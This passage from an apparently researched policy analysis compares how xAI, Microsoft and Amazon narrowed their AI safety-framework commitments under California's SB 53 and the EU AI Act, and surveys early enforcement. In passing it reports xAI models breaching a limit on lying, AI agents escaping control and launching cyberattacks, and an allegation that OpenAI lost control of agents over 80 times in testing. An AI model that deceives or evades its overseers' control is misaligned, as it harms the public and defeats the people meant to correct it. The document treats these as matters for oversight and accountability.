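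Microsoft now repeats its deeper assessment only after a change in the model's risk. Anchoring can't explain this, because neither law contains that rule. Legal exposure might, since an outsider who learned the dates of two assessments could prove that Microsoft had missed a fixed deadline. But the same is true of the six-month screening, which Microsoft kept. Microsoft probably dropped one deadline and kept the other because the deeper assessment must cost far more than the screening.

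Amazon kept a firm promise and was probably outside SB 53, which fits the idea that legal exposure leads companies to narrow their commitments. But Microsoft was probably outside the act too, and it narrowed its text. With only three companies, and doubt about whether the law covers two of them, nobody can separate the effect of the law from the habits of each company.

### Frameworks before the laws took effect

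Vague commitments were common before any law could penalize a company for breaking them. In a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They scored each framework on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and governs its own decisions, and they published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

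Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves some judgment.

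All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. A typical framework therefore already contained few firm commitments that a company could remove to reduce its legal exposure under SB 53.

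The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. It came out in 2025, before SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Some companies may have anticipated the laws, but if frameworks were already loosening before any penalty was in force, legal exposure can explain only part of the later narrowing. xAI's change from "would" to "may" in August 2025, for example, came before SB 53 became law.

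The study also can't measure what the revisions did, because it covers Microsoft's original framework, not the February 2026 version, and came out before xAI's June rewrite. It has no SaferAI score for either company's later text to compare with the old one, so it serves as a baseline for the industry.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, after SB 53 took effect but before xAI rewrote its framework. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies, which did not include Microsoft or Amazon. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, with an F overall and a D for its safety framework.

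The institute's main criticism of xAI's framework was that no procedure linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds were in effect not binding. This slightly overstates the problem with the text, because xAI did present its 1-in-20 limit as a criterion for deployment, but it fairly describes xAI's conduct, given the two breaches of the lying limit. The criticism also slightly weakens the argument that legal exposure explains xAI's narrower commitments. xAI had already surrounded its limits with exceptions, so it would have had some defense in court even if it had kept them.

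The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, had published fuller versions of their safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also wrote that these frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Longer documents with few firm limits are roughly what one would expect if companies were writing to comply with a law that requires descriptions.

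### Other explanations

xAI may have removed tests from its framework because they had gone out of date. This is a good explanation for the 50% limit on lying, because Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored below 2% on the corrected version of the test, so the limit didn't constrain either model. But the natural response would have been to tighten the limit, and xAI could have set it at 10% without affecting either model. Microsoft committed to a rule for choosing tests, so that it stops using those that have become too easy. xAI also still reports results on some of the tests it removed, so it evidently doesn't consider all of them obsolete.

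Publishing detail may also have been a security risk. That would best explain why xAI removed its list of blocked steps towards biological and chemical weapons, because an attacker could use the list to see which steps xAI wasn't blocking. It doesn't explain most of xAI's other deletions or how often Microsoft reviews its framework.

A company with one text for several laws might drop whatever doesn't suit all of them. AEI counts three states with such laws, in addition to the EU's rules. Having several laws to satisfy explains why Microsoft defines its framework's scope by reference to "applicable laws", which saves it from rewriting the framework each time another state legislates. It doesn't explain xAI's June text, which follows the Code but leaves out parts of California's list. A document meant for several regimes should include everything that any of them requires, as METR's template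 does. Having several laws to satisfy may even increase exposure, since more than one authority could act on the same broken promise.

Finally, leading companies had already loosened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI and Microsoft attract less criticism for loosening their commitments by a smaller amount when the companies with the best reputations have done the same.

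But neither company copied that retreat. Microsoft kept its promise to pause development and deployment, and xAI adopted its first condition for halting development. They mostly withdrew numbers and dates. Their peers' example may have made narrowing easier, but it doesn't explain which promises the two companies narrowed.

xAI may also have had a reason unconnected with AI law. Its parent, SpaceX, was heading for a stock-market listing around the time of the June rewrite, and a company selling shares to the public has to be careful about statements it might fail to live up to. This would be exposure too, but to investors and not to California's Attorney General.

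### What regulators have done so far

No regulator had penalized anyone under either regime when xAI and Microsoft published their revisions, so they could only have been reacting to enforcement they expected. The enforcement record since then is short, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the AI Act. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, did not identify them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler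 leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Given the number of recipients, at least one of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon was probably among them.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). These are early steps, and the AI Office has limited staff to go further, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

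In California, The Midas Project made the most relevant public complaint in September, alleging that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by failing to follow its own framework. In May, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model in four risk categories and give it a tier from one to three in each. Forlini found no tiers in the documents for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the act.

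OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer document. The objection is serious because it came two months after the Hugging Face attack.

The complaint illustrates the exposure argument, since OpenAI faced more legal trouble than xAI for having written the clearer document. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its tiers only because OpenAI had written that it would assign them. xAI never promised to publish a model's tier, so a watchdog would struggle to make the same accusation against xAI.

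The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has so far taken a different approach. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November it sued. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

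The attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 could still play some part in the case because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

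Even without SB 53, the complaint relies on what OpenAI had promised. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments while not following its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), a company spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

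If the state wins on that point, publishing a safety promise will be risky for companies of any size, whether or not they have trained a model above SB 53's threshold. Microsoft and Amazon are due to review their frameworks by February 2027. If either removes firm commitments then, the lawsuit will be a more convincing explanation than SB 53 was for Microsoft's first revision.

Searches in early December 2026 found no case under SB 53's own penalty provision, and no public action by the Attorney General or the AI Office against xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Either authority could be investigating without having announced it. xAI looks like the most likely target of the three, since the lack of a justification for its June rewrite would be fairly easy to prove.

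### Whether enforceable minimums are worth the lost detail

Losing some voluntary detail may be acceptable in exchange for rules that the state can enforce. xAI set a precise limit on lying and broke it twice in 2025, with no consequence beyond bad press. A large frontier developer can't escape SB 53's basic duties by editing its framework, and those duties also apply to companies that would never have made voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although whether SB 53 covers any of them depends on the size of their training runs and their ties to California.

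The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, supports a version of this view. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, whether outsiders can test xAI's claims matters more than whether xAI promises a particular number.

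Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California must make early. That choice affects companies' legal exposure. If the state required measurable thresholds in the public text, deleting a number would itself be a violation, and fear of penalties would push companies to keep it.

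For now, there is little outside checking of what the companies disclose. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that the companies write most of the disclosures themselves and that nothing sets a standard a model must meet before release. California has since passed a law creating government-approved auditors, and another law will require AI auditors to register starting in 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one.

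The public therefore lost more than it gained from xAI's changes. xAI replaced two limits, one of which outsiders could test themselves, with a process that only xAI and perhaps the AI Office can inspect. The effect of Microsoft's changes was closer to even. Microsoft dropped two deadlines that outsiders had little means of checking, and it now describes how it handles incidents in terms that a regulator could hold it to.

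California may soon make some safety standards mandatory. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two days after that deadline, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Companies would have to meet the state's standards whatever their own frameworks said, so legal exposure would no longer be a reason to promise less on the subjects those standards cover. Moses expects federal resistance to any binding requirement, since a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.
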